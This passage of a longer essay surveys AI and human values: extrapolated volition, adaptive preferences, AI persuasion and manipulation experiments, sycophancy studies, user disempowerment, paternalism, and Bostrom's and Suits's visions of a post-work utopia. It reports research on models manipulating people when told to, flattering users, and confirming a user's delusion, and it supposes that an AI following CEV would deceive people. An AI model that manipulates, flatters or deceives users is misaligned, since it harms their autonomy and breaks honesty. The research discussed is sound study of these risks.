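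*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that CEV is a useful way to think about AI. It discusses a similar story in which fundamentalists and an atheist agree not to impose their moralities on each other. People could agree on that while agreeing on almost nothing else. Their agreement would be enough for a framework in which they live in separate communities, though not for a single way of life. But the programmers in the story already suspect that they might be wrong. Someone who is certain that unbelief ruins souls might still want to save his neighbours from it, however long he reflected.

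*Positive Alignment* (2026) keeps the aim of helping people flourish but does not assume that flourishing has one coherent endpoint. It assumes that many actors will pursue different goals, which seems safer when planning for many societies.

### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky would begin with the wishes of all humans alive at the time. Animals, digital minds and people not yet born would have no say unless the extrapolated humans gave them one.

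Yudkowsky worried that only 20 per cent of people might be kind, even after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent could then approve a rule that anyone may do anything with their own computing power, including creating minds and torturing them. They would lose nothing by it, and it would permit the hell polises he had wanted a Sysop to prevent. He admitted this was a real possibility but refused to rule it out with a bill of rights. He expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten, and he thought that programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world.

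*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues instead for constraints that even extrapolated wishes can't override. An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of some kindly deception, but a fixed rule of honesty would stop it. The other fixed requirements are accuracy, competence and predictable rules, which almost any goal needs. These requirements alone would not protect the victims in a hell polis, so a rule against torture would need another justification, which would be easy to find. Yudkowsky's fear of getting rights wrong is a reasonable objection to a long list of them, but a weak reason to leave out a rule against torture.

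Personal universes would avoid majority rule by giving each person what she alone would want. Yudkowsky rejected this as a starting point because people could later move from a collective procedure to an individual one, but not the other way. He also pointed out that a six-month-old baby has no plan to become an adult. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's wishes might turn it into a very intelligent infant, which would horrify its parents.

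### Wishes shaped by deprivation

People who can't have something often stop wanting it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called preferences that change in this way adaptive preferences. The book's title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to live with a limit, because the fox neither chooses to change his taste nor notices that it has changed.

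In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They did not think of their condition as unhealthy until a government programme taught them about it, and then they began to demand better. An AI that had asked them what they wanted before the programme might have concluded that they were content.

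"Knew more" deals well with their case because they lacked information, but it helps less with a woman who, like those Okin described, was raised to believe in obedience. She may wish she were more obedient. An AI that made her more like the person she wished to be would then reinforce the effect of her upbringing, unless it first examined how she came to have that wish.

Nussbaum's solution was a list of things that everyone should be able to do, such as live in good health and take part in politics, whether or not they now want to. People may still decline, as when someone who has enough to eat chooses to fast. This limits the danger of imposing a way of life, but whoever writes the list still decides what belongs on it. Modest wishes also shouldn't all be treated as signs of deprivation. As with the Amish, seeing who stays in a way of life once everyone has the means to leave would be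 better evidence of what people want than a theory about their upbringing.

### The person who says no

Friends who act "for your own good" are often wrong, and sometimes they are serving themselves. Yudkowsky therefore thought that one person should never extrapolate another's wishes beyond what the other would readily accept. If someone has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that decision.

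Yudkowsky did not apply this rule to a superintelligence. In his view, a genie that warns Fred that his wish will kill him, and then grants it because Fred tells it to stop arguing, has done something close to murder. A genie can also predict the result far better than a friend could, but it has far more power to abuse, and Fred can't check its predictions. Fred would have no veto over what CEV did, and if he objected, Yudkowsky thought that silence might be a suitable reply, because people should work out their own philosophies instead of taking orders from an imaginary god.

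*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that the standard for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to her own ends. Distance is meant to guard against such an alien standard, since the AI should hesitate to act on wishes she can't yet understand. But it doesn't protect her when the distance is short and she won't listen, even though the AI predicts that she would agree if she did.

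A person's refusal could reasonably settle any matter that affects only her and that she can later reverse. Fred may take box A, open it and come back for box B. The case for extrapolation is stronger where a mistake would be permanent, or where the AI has to choose one set of rules that binds everybody.

### Taking people at their word

The simplest alternative is for the AI to do what people ask. They can see whether it has obeyed, and nobody has to trust its theory of who they might become. If it tells them the relevant facts first, it avoids mistakes like Fred's without overruling anyone. But people also ask for things out of habit, pressure or addiction, and a request alone doesn't show whether someone made it for one of these reasons.

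AI developers have mostly relied on people's choices to learn what they want. In a common training method, people compare two answers from a model, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 per cent did not define or describe values, 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, and 91 per cent did not say which group's values they meant. These figures are rough, because the researchers agreed only about three quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values. They also drew their sample from work citing four well-known papers that helped establish training on human feedback, which makes a focus on preferences more likely.

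*Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people form some of their preferences while using an AI, so an AI could satisfy those preferences perfectly by shaping them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a general assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate those standards. Similarly, a doctor should not simply prescribe whatever a patient requests. This proposal addresses how an AI should behave at work more than what kind of future it should help to build.

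Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want both AI systems and institutions to respond to what people value. They argue that a ranking of options leaves out people's reasons. It can record that a society stopped preferring slavery, but not that the change was an improvement. Written principles such as "be helpful" are too vague to settle whether helping a student means giving him the answers to his exam. They instead propose "thick models of value", which record what a person cares about, why, and how these concerns relate to each other. If a man asks for help with his health, an AI using such a model might find out that he wants to enjoy being active, and would not simply try to make him live as long as possible.

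Oliver Klingefjord, a co-author of *Full-Stack Alignment*, and others have built a process for mapping which values people consider wisest in a given situation. A chatbot interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in making the choice. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser, and a computer combines these judgments into a map. Edelman and colleagues report that 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans thought both the process and the result fair, even if their own value did not win.

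This approach is much more modest than CEV, and people can check it. Participants do the reflecting themselves, so nobody has to predict what they would think after centuries of growth. But a process that people consider fair can still give a bad answer, and agreement in one country is little evidence of agreement worldwide. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

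The designers also decide what counts as a value. Their process filters out slogans and anything that is only a means to something else. Some participants first wanted the chatbot to tell the girl what the Bible says. After the interview, they spoke of connecting her choice to her own faith and conscience. That may have been what they cared about all along, but a believer who thinks scripture has authority over conscience would say the interview replaced his value with a different one.

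## Keeping a choice one's own

The believer who changed his answer after an interview with a chatbot was free to say anything he liked, but he may still have come away with somebody else's values. This could happen on a much larger scale if people spend their lives talking to superintelligent AIs. A woman could have ample resources, the right to leave any society and a thousand societies to choose from, and still end up in one because an AI talked her into it, because she had stopped making her own decisions, or because she once accepted an offer she had refused for years. She could also change her own desires so thoroughly that she would never regret the change.

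### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Suppose a man asks an AI whether he should join a monastery. The AI informs him if it answers his questions accurately, including about how many monks leave, whether or not the answers favour joining. It persuades him if it selects true points in favour of joining and presents them well. It manipulates him if it waits until he is grieving and then tells him that nobody outside will ever understand him.

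*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes kinds of influence by how they work. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons openly, and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens his ability to reason, and deception is the kind of manipulation that deliberately gives him a false belief. Coercion forcibly restricts his options, while nudging changes how they are presented. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as harmful even if it fails or leads to a good result. On this view, an AI that manipulates a man into joining a monastery has wronged him, even if the life there suits him perfectly.

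Their team at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using questions about policy, money and health. The model could manipulate people when told to, and it changed what they believed and did. But the number of manipulative tricks it used did not reliably predict how much people changed, so an inspector who only counted tricks could misjudge an AI's influence. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares eight ways of measuring persuasion, also reports that some of the more capable models decline manipulative tasks. A low score may therefore show that a model is unwilling rather than unable to manipulate people, and its owner could train it to be willing.

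### How persuasive AI already is

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without knowing which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, which went up to £1,000 for all but the random members of the public. The debaters among them also chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

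| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Speed seems to explain the AI's lead. It wrote 294-word messages almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, roughly one every 23 seconds. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones because people mostly could not tell them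 apart.

These results make persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation. The researchers had told the AI to persuade by giving information, which sounds like rational persuasion, but nobody can scrutinise a new claim every 23 seconds. Even an AI that said only true things could bypass a person's judgment by making claims faster than the person could assess them.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more.

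Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

None of this shows that an AI could talk someone into a whole way of life. Changing your mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, whereas a man who joins a monastery gives up his home and sees little of his friends, who will probably argue with him first. The experiments used strangers, and people may find someone they know and trust more persuasive than any AI. But an AI companion would have years to persuade him, rather than 14 minutes. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, but if they did,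 and each conversation shifted his view by a lasting 1.9 points, 26 conversations would move him about half the length of the scale.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which Soh and colleagues randomly assigned people to reflect on their careers over four days, either in conversation with an AI or by writing in an online journal. Those who talked to the AI ended up less committed to their career plans. The fall in commitment doesn't show whether the change was good for them. A student whose parents had chosen medicine for her might benefit from reconsidering, but the AI could also have made her doubt a plan that suited her.

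### Letting the AI decide

People can hand their decisions over to an AI even if it doesn't want to influence anyone. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Losing a skill or deferring to someone else doesn't count unless it has one of those three results. For example, a sailor who can no longer steer by the stars because she uses GPS is no less empowered.

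A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using Claude itself to rate the conversations. The most common severe form was a risk of false beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion that spies were following him. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. That rate is low, but at that rate a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Severe cases of people handing over their moral judgments or their decisions were rarer, but each kind appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

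The risk was much greater in the conversations that matter most for choosing how to live. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked Claude what to say to a partner, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message.

In 0.018 per cent of conversations, someone appeared to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. In 0.048 per cent, someone seemed to have adopted a false belief, and most of those people expressed no regret. The true numbers are probably higher, because people don't always return to a chatbot to report what went wrong. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, so training an AI on such ratings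 alone might make the problem worse.

One reason people like these conversations is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models stories from an online forum whose readers had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the storyteller was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic AI or a more candid one. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI trusted it more, rated themselves about a point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to make amends.

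Flattery may also affect how people see their friends. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed their problems with a sycophantic AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 per cent wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

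But flattering advice can still be better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Their AI made 63 per cent more arguments for a person's first leaning than against it. Yet on average, people who talked to it moved away from that leaning, compared with people who had no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the opposite. People who used the AI probably moved away because it also told them things they had not thought of. A more sycophantic version weakened this benefit, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

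These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because Cheng and Ibrahim compared a flattering AI with a franker one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI with no AI. People may also have less pride at stake in an investment than in a quarrel with a sister. A reasonable reading is that today's AI advisers help with many decisions but are least reliable when people most want to hear that they are right.

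Frank advice could create dependence too. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. How close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them, so wiping an AI's memory would not prevent attachment. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky distinguishes two dangers in getting help from someone much stronger. The help may be so powerful that the outcome no longer depends on what you choose, or you may trust it so much that you stop using your own strength. A superintelligence that always gave perfect advice would pose the second danger even if it never overruled anybody.

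### Options that leave people worse off

Yudkowsky argued in *Harmful Options* that gaining an option can harm people even if they know it is worse and never take it. In theory, this couldn't happen to a perfectly rational person, because she could go on doing what she did before. But people need effort to refuse something tempting, and a video game with an easier route always in view would probably be less fun even for a player who never took it. He imagined a Devil who makes someone miserable just by following him around with offers he always refuses.

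*Devil's Offers*, an essay from December 2008, considers a civilisation that constantly offers people customised drugs or a permanent escape into virtual reality. Giving in just once in a lifetime could leave a person with a permanent addiction or a badly edited brain.

Longer lives make this danger much greater. Suppose a woman has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving in each day. Over ten years, the chance that she gives in at least once is about 31 per cent. Over a hundred years it is 97 per cent, and over a thousand it is practically certain. If the effects lasted a week, she would lose about one week every 27 years and hardly notice. But if they are permanent, she can expect to spend most of a very long life in a state she always meant to avoid. Her resolve might strengthen with practice, but someone selling the drug could use AI to find the day when she was weakest.

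The evidence is mixed for the milder claim that having many options is itself bad for people. *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000), by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, describes a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop that sometimes offered 24 jams and sometimes six. The larger display attracted 60 per cent of passers-by and the smaller one 40 per cent. But only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one.

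Later experiments often failed to find such an effect. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) and found an average effect of almost zero, though it varied a lot between experiments. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Alexander Chernev and colleagues concluded that too much choice does cause trouble when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people don't know what they want, or they have to choose rather than just browse.

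Choosing a way of life is likely to meet all of those conditions, so the near-zero average for jam and chocolate is only partly reassuring. An AI could cut a million possible societies down to five that might suit a particular person. That would probably make the list short enough, but whoever drew it up would have more influence over her than any debater.

### Choices that nobody can regret

Nadia has played the violin for thirty years and is often unhappy, because she never plays as well as she wants to. An AI offers to edit her brain so that she no longer cares about music and wants only to sit and watch the sea. The numbers show how good each life would be by the standards she has before and after the edit.

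| | She keeps playing | She watches the sea |
|---|---|---|
| By what she wants now | 6 | 2 |
| By what she would want after the edit | 1 | 10 |

If she accepts the edit in a bad week, she will be very content. She will say she doesn't regret it, and if the AI offers to change her back, she will refuse, since she would be giving up a 10 for a 1. Even a perfectly reversible edit could therefore be permanent in practice, because the only person who would have wanted to reverse it no longer exists. Nearly all edited people would say in a survey that they were satisfied, whatever the edits had done to them.

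The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a similar problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines that all your friends have become vampires, and they tell you that they love it and that you can't understand what it is like until you try. Their testimony is sincere but not much help, because becoming a vampire may have changed what they care about. Paul thinks some ordinary choices, such as having a first child, are like this. But parents usually keep most of their old desires, so they can miss sleeping late or wish they had waited, whereas Nadia keeps no desire that could make her miss the violin.

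Editing one's desires is sometimes plainly good. A man who hates his craving for heroin wants it gone now and will be glad afterwards. The difficulty arises when the earlier self would object to the result, which can happen gradually even if the person approves each change. Nadia might agree to care one per cent less about music, find that it helped, and agree again each month until she became someone who would have appalled her at the start. People have always changed a great deal over a lifetime, but slowly, and with friends who remembered what they used to be like.

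### Safeguards

The obvious defence against persuasion is an AI adviser loyal to the user. It could check 37 claims as quickly as another AI made them, and tell the man with the monastery brochure which were false and what the brochure left out. Without such an adviser, requiring recruiters' AIs to write at human speed would help, but they would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater. People can easily mistake flattery for loyalty, so users' approval is a poor test of an adviser, and somebody independent would have to check whether its advice turned out well. A good adviser would also sometimes ask the user what she thinks before it answers, because otherwise, in protecting her from other people's influence, it would make her depend on its own.

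Waiting periods also help against persuasion. If only about a seventh of a conversation's effect is left after some months, a man who must wait a year before taking a permanent vow will mostly be deciding for himself, provided the recruiter leaves him alone in the meantime. The wait would be a small burden for long-lived people, since a year out of a thousand is about the same fraction of a life as a month out of eighty years. But waiting does not help much with dependence, which may deepen as long as the person keeps using the AI.

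People can learn things about a community from a trial stay that no adviser could tell them. A trial works well if the person can return much as she was, but badly if it changes what she wants, since nobody can safely try out a permanent addiction. Communities might also treat visitors better than they treat members. For edits like Nadia's, a better trial would reverse the edit automatically after a month unless she had arranged otherwise beforehand. She would then decide whether to make it permanent, with her old desires back and some memory of the sea. She still wouldn't be a neutral judge of the two lives, for the reasons Sobel gave about informed advisers, but she would know much more than before.

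A backup of Nadia from before the edit protects her only if she has said in advance when someone should use it. Doctors could use the backup to repair an accident, but the edited Nadia would never ask them to. If they restored the old version anyway, they would be destroying a contented person who had begged them not to. They could instead wake the copy and let it live beside her, but that would create a second person without saving the first.

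Limits that people set for themselves in advance are probably the best protection against tempting offers. Britain's Gamstop scheme lets gamblers bar themselves from licensed betting websites for six months, a year or five years, and they cannot cancel early. A woman could similarly tell the central enforcer never to let anyone offer her a permanent drug, which would spare her both the effort of refusing and the risk of giving in. She might later have good reasons to change her mind, so she should be able to lift the limit, but only after a delay. If the delay were a year, she could not get the drug because of one bad day, and if she still wanted it when the year was over, it would be harder to call her choice a lapse.

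### When protection becomes paternalism

Liberals will object that these safeguards put somebody else in charge of people's lives. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good. An AI that may delay a choice because it might be a mistake has to judge which choices might be mistakes, and its judgments could reflect its builders' prejudices. The elders of a strict community could use the same safeguards to argue that a young woman who wants to leave is acting on impulse and should wait five years, or that every outside book is manipulation.

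Mill himself allowed two exceptions. A passer-by may pull a man back from a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Nor should anybody be able to sell himself into slavery, since he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. Joel Feinberg later defended "soft" paternalism, which interferes only to make sure that a choice is voluntary and then lets the person go ahead. This would allow a waiting period, but not a permanent ban unless the person asked for one.

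Yudkowsky offered another reply in *Devil's Offers*. He argued that stopping people from using dangerous powers they have grown wise enough to acquire would need justification, but that a superintelligence takes nothing away from people by declining to hand them such powers before they are ready. He admitted that he had avoided this line of thought, less because he feared "superintelligent paternalism" himself than because he feared what other people would say.

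The distinction is useful but has limits. An AI that withheld a cure for cancer until people were wise enough to find it would also take away nothing they had, but few people would approve. Withholding a gift is easiest to defend when the gift could destroy the recipient's ability to judge it, which is true of Nadia's edit but not of a cure.

A policy can meet most of the liberal objection if it restricts sellers before buyers and delays only steps that people can't take back. The young woman who wants to leave her community should not have to wait, because she can usually return. The man joining the monastery should be able to move in tomorrow, but should have to wait before having his doubts surgically removed. People should also be able to appeal a delay to someone other than the AI that imposed it, though under a single Sysop there might be nobody else to hear the appeal.

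The hardest case is someone who waits the full year, hears the best advice, tries the edit for a month, and still wants to spend the rest of time enjoying one simple pleasure. Many people would be horrified. But an enforcer that stopped him would be imposing its own view of a good life on a man who had harmed nobody and had done everything anyone could reasonably ask to make sure the choice was his.

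## What people would do when nothing needs doing

Someone who wants to enjoy one simple pleasure forever knows what he wants to do. Most people would want more variety, but they do much of what fills their lives, such as earning a living or keeping fit, partly because they have to. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would become of people if they no longer had to do these things.

### First jobs, then everything else

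Bostrom thinks people would become unnecessary in two stages. In the first, which he calls shallow redundancy, machines do every paid job better and more cheaply. A few jobs might last longer because customers want a conscious being to do them, but the writer Calum Chace points out that conscious machines could take those too. People would still have plenty to do, such as painting, gardening and bringing up children. *Book review*, a discussion on LessWrong, notes that retired people and children already live without jobs, and nobody thinks of them as failures. Bostrom wants schools to prepare everyone for this stage by teaching them to enjoy and appreciate things, instead of mostly teaching them to be useful, as schools do now.

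In the second stage, deep redundancy, effort loses its point outside work too. Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia* gives two examples from the book. Tiny robots could condition a person's muscles while she slept, so she would not need to exercise, and an AI could edit her brain to give her a new language without study. Bostrom includes parenting too, and Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes him as writing that if an AI could build a perfect substitute for parents, you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting".

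In these examples, people lose their reason to act only so far as they care about the result. A woman who swims in a cold lake only to keep fit has no reason to swim once a machine can keep her fit, but she still has one if she enjoys the lake. The parenting example is weaker than it looks, because a child may want her own father to read to her even if he reads badly. It also depends on the assumption that a good childhood is something parents provide, but many parents would call it a relationship they are part of.

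Bostrom calls a world with no practical problems left a "solved world". Its people live in a "post-instrumental" condition, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Some wishes would still go unmet, since two billionaires can't both own the longest yacht, but working harder would not help either of them. In a "plastic" world, people can also reshape anything physical as they please, including their own bodies and brains. Bostrom calls full control over one's own mind "autopotency". Someone who has it can switch off feelings of boredom or uselessness.

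The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that a solved world would last. Like Hutter, he expects minds that copy themselves to compete for resources. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that anyone who wants to turn a mountain into candy will find that ten thousand superintelligences want to use it for something else. A central enforcer that limited copying might prevent this. But even without limits, competition would give ordinary people little to do, because they would be no more use in a contest between superintelligences than in a solved world.

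### What Bostrom thinks would survive

Pleasure is the easiest value to keep when nothing needs doing. In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom says that pleasure may be the most important value, although it is the least interesting to discuss. He suspects that people who look down on it would change their minds if they tried what the technology could offer. They might, but their approval would be weak evidence of pleasure's importance, because a strong enough pleasure could change what they care about, as the edit to Nadia's brain did.

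Besides pleasure, he includes what he calls experience texture, the content of an experience as distinct from how good it feels. People could take pleasure in beautiful things or in understanding something true, and better brains would let them appreciate far more. This too would remain when nothing needs doing. Even if scientists had no discoveries left to make, anyone could study the ones already made.

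It is harder to say whether life would stay interesting. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character called Peer rewires his brain to love carving furniture legs, and he makes more than a hundred thousand of them without ever being bored. As Chace explains it, Bostrom argues that people could abolish boredom but not boringness, and Peer's life is boring whether or not he notices. Someone who thinks only feelings matter will not see what is wrong with it. For everyone else, Bostrom offers a modest consolation, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. A reader might get nothing more from Shakespeare after a few decades, but a cup of tea on her 200th birthday may be as good as one a century earlier.

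Purpose is in more danger. Bostrom uses the word for something worthwhile that a person has to work at for some time, using her own abilities. In a solved world, she could nearly always ask an AI to do it instead. She could give herself an artificial purpose by choosing a goal and ruling out the easy ways to reach it, as golfers do when they refuse to carry the ball to the hole. But she might feel she was only pretending, because the goal didn't need to be reached.

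Bostrom thinks people could give one another real purposes. If a friend you care about wants you to do something yourself, no machine can do it for you. He admits that the bare version of this idea is a bit hokey. The Astral Codex Ten review imagines one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has somebody to save, and finds this gimmicky. The idea works much better when the wish already exists and isn't invented to provide a purpose. A grandmother who wants her grandson to sing at her birthday wants it for her own sake, and a recording won't satisfy her. Traditions are similar, since a family that sent robots to observe its fasts would no longer be observing them. These purposes are real, though they might take up only a few hours a week.

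He also thinks people would notice what he calls "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares these values to stars hidden by daylight, because urgent needs now keep people from noticing them.

Whether people's lives would still have meaning depends on what meaning is. In the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, as Hammerton explains it, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces something of value, and people whose effort is redundant can't do that. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good that exists. In his own theory, a person's life has meaning if she has a purpose that takes up much of it and lies beyond her everyday concerns. A monk might have such a purpose without being useful to anybody.

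Bostrom is optimistic overall, but he doesn't say how much pleasure would make up for how much lost purpose. Hammerton thinks readers need that calculation. The other reviewers quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* are blunter, and one complains that after a long build-up the book runs out of time and leaves its question unanswered. *Book review* suggests looking instead to some Eastern traditions that teach people to give up their attachment to purpose, an approach Bostrom mentions only briefly. If these traditions are right, a solved world would take away something people are better off without.

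### Games

The philosopher Bernard Suits (2014) had considered a very similar world in *The Grasshopper*, first published in 1978. Its hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants store food, and then starves. Before he dies, he describes a Utopia in which machines supply every material good on request, nobody has psychological troubles, and scientists have found out everything. He concludes that people would have nothing left to do but play games.

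This is more plausible given how broadly he defines a game. His short definition is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and his longer one has four parts.

| Part of a game | What it is | In golf |
|---|---|---|
| Prelusory goal | A result you can describe without mentioning the game | The ball is in the hole |
| Lusory means | The ways of getting there that the rules allow | Hitting the ball with a club |
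| Constitutive rules | Rules that forbid better means in favour of worse ones | No carrying the ball by hand |
| Lusory attitude | Accepting the rules because they make the activity possible | Wanting to play golf |

"Lusory" comes from the Latin word for play. The goal is "prelusory" because it exists before the game does, whereas winning can be described only in terms of the game, as Suits explains in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026). Someone who climbs Everest is playing a game in this sense if she wants to be at the top and would refuse a helicopter. Suits imagines a man called John Striver, who grows tired of leisure in Utopia and wants to build houses. Nobody needs his houses, since machines build better ones instantly, but he can still build them as a game. Another man, William Seeker, wants to solve a scientific problem. He could look up the answer, but he would rather work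 it out, as people do with crosswords.

Mitchell says in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* that writers on games usually quote the book's short definition and ignore the rest. Others have taken its Utopia more seriously. Vossen (2020) describes the background to the Utopia as a conflict between the ants' ideology of work and the Grasshopper's ideology of play. *Utopia and the meaning of life* treats Utopia as a way to think about the present, and draws the lesson that people should look for challenges worth overcoming for their own sake. That is good advice for someone with a job and some free time, but it doesn't show that such challenges could replace everything else.

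Many people would say that games could not replace needed work, because an effort is worth more when someone needs it. A woman who nursed her mother through a long illness may be proud of it because it mattered whether she did it well. She would not get the same pride from nursing a healthy volunteer under strict rules. Bernard Suits anticipated this objection in *The Grasshopper*. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the Strivers and Seekers can't bear to be only playing. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are worth more than the machines' houses and that old scientific problems need solving again. Then they persuade everybody else and outlaw the machines.

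The vision is a prediction about how people would feel, and they might feel that way even if games were worth playing. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, who admires Suits's account, argued in *Games and the Good* (2006) that succeeding at something difficult is valuable even when the goal is trivial, though it is better if the goal is also good. On this view, utopians would lose the added value of pursuing good goals, but a world in which nobody falls ill would be worth that loss.

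In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander worries that technology could spoil competitive sport. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could tell every weightlifter exactly how much she would lift in two years, and a competition would only confirm the prediction. The richest athlete might also buy the best robot body. Designers could respond by handicapping players or inventing games with more luck and variety. Alexander prefers Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where machines will not help, so that someone who fell into a crevasse would really die. An injured climber might change her mind, so the zone would need a safe word, and then somebody would ask for a zone without one. Even real danger would not make the climb necessary, because the climber chose it and nobody else benefits from it.

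### A virtual utopia

The philosopher and legal scholar John Danaher built on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), summarised in New Books Network's "John Danaher, *Automation and Utopia*". Danaher thinks the end of work would be good, because most jobs are bad for most of the people who do them. He worries more about automation outside work. If machines make the discoveries and solve the social problems, they cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world.

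In Futures Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, he considers two responses. People could merge with machines to remain useful, or they could stop trying to be useful and live what he calls virtual lives. He prefers the second. Cyborgs would have to keep competing, which would preserve much of what is wrong with work, and they would depend on whoever supplied their parts. Keeping up with a superintelligence might also require replacing so much of a person's brain that little of the original person would remain.

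Danaher calls a life "virtual" if its activities take place in settings where the stakes are low, usually because people have agreed on the rules. He does not mainly mean computer simulation, and he counts a game of football as well as a video game. The skill, the friendships and the feelings are real. He combines Suits's games with Nozick's framework, so that people can choose which games to live by and which communities to play them in. A cabinetmaker in this utopia might spend forty years getting better at dovetail joints, among people who can tell a good one from a bad one. Nobody would need her cabinets, but people who love a craft often say they care more about doing it well than about who buys the result.

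Danaher's proposal has a serious weakness, because somebody has to look after the world in which the settings exist. People who had left all the serious decisions to machines for three generations might be unable to tell whether the machines were still deciding well. This is the problem of gradual disempowerment again, except that people would have chosen it. They could keep some roles, such as judging appeals or deciding what the enforcer may do. Alexander suggests that politics might be one of the last sources of meaning in a solved world. But those roles would be worth holding only if the decisions had real consequences, and life would become less virtual as those consequences grew.

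### Fun Theory

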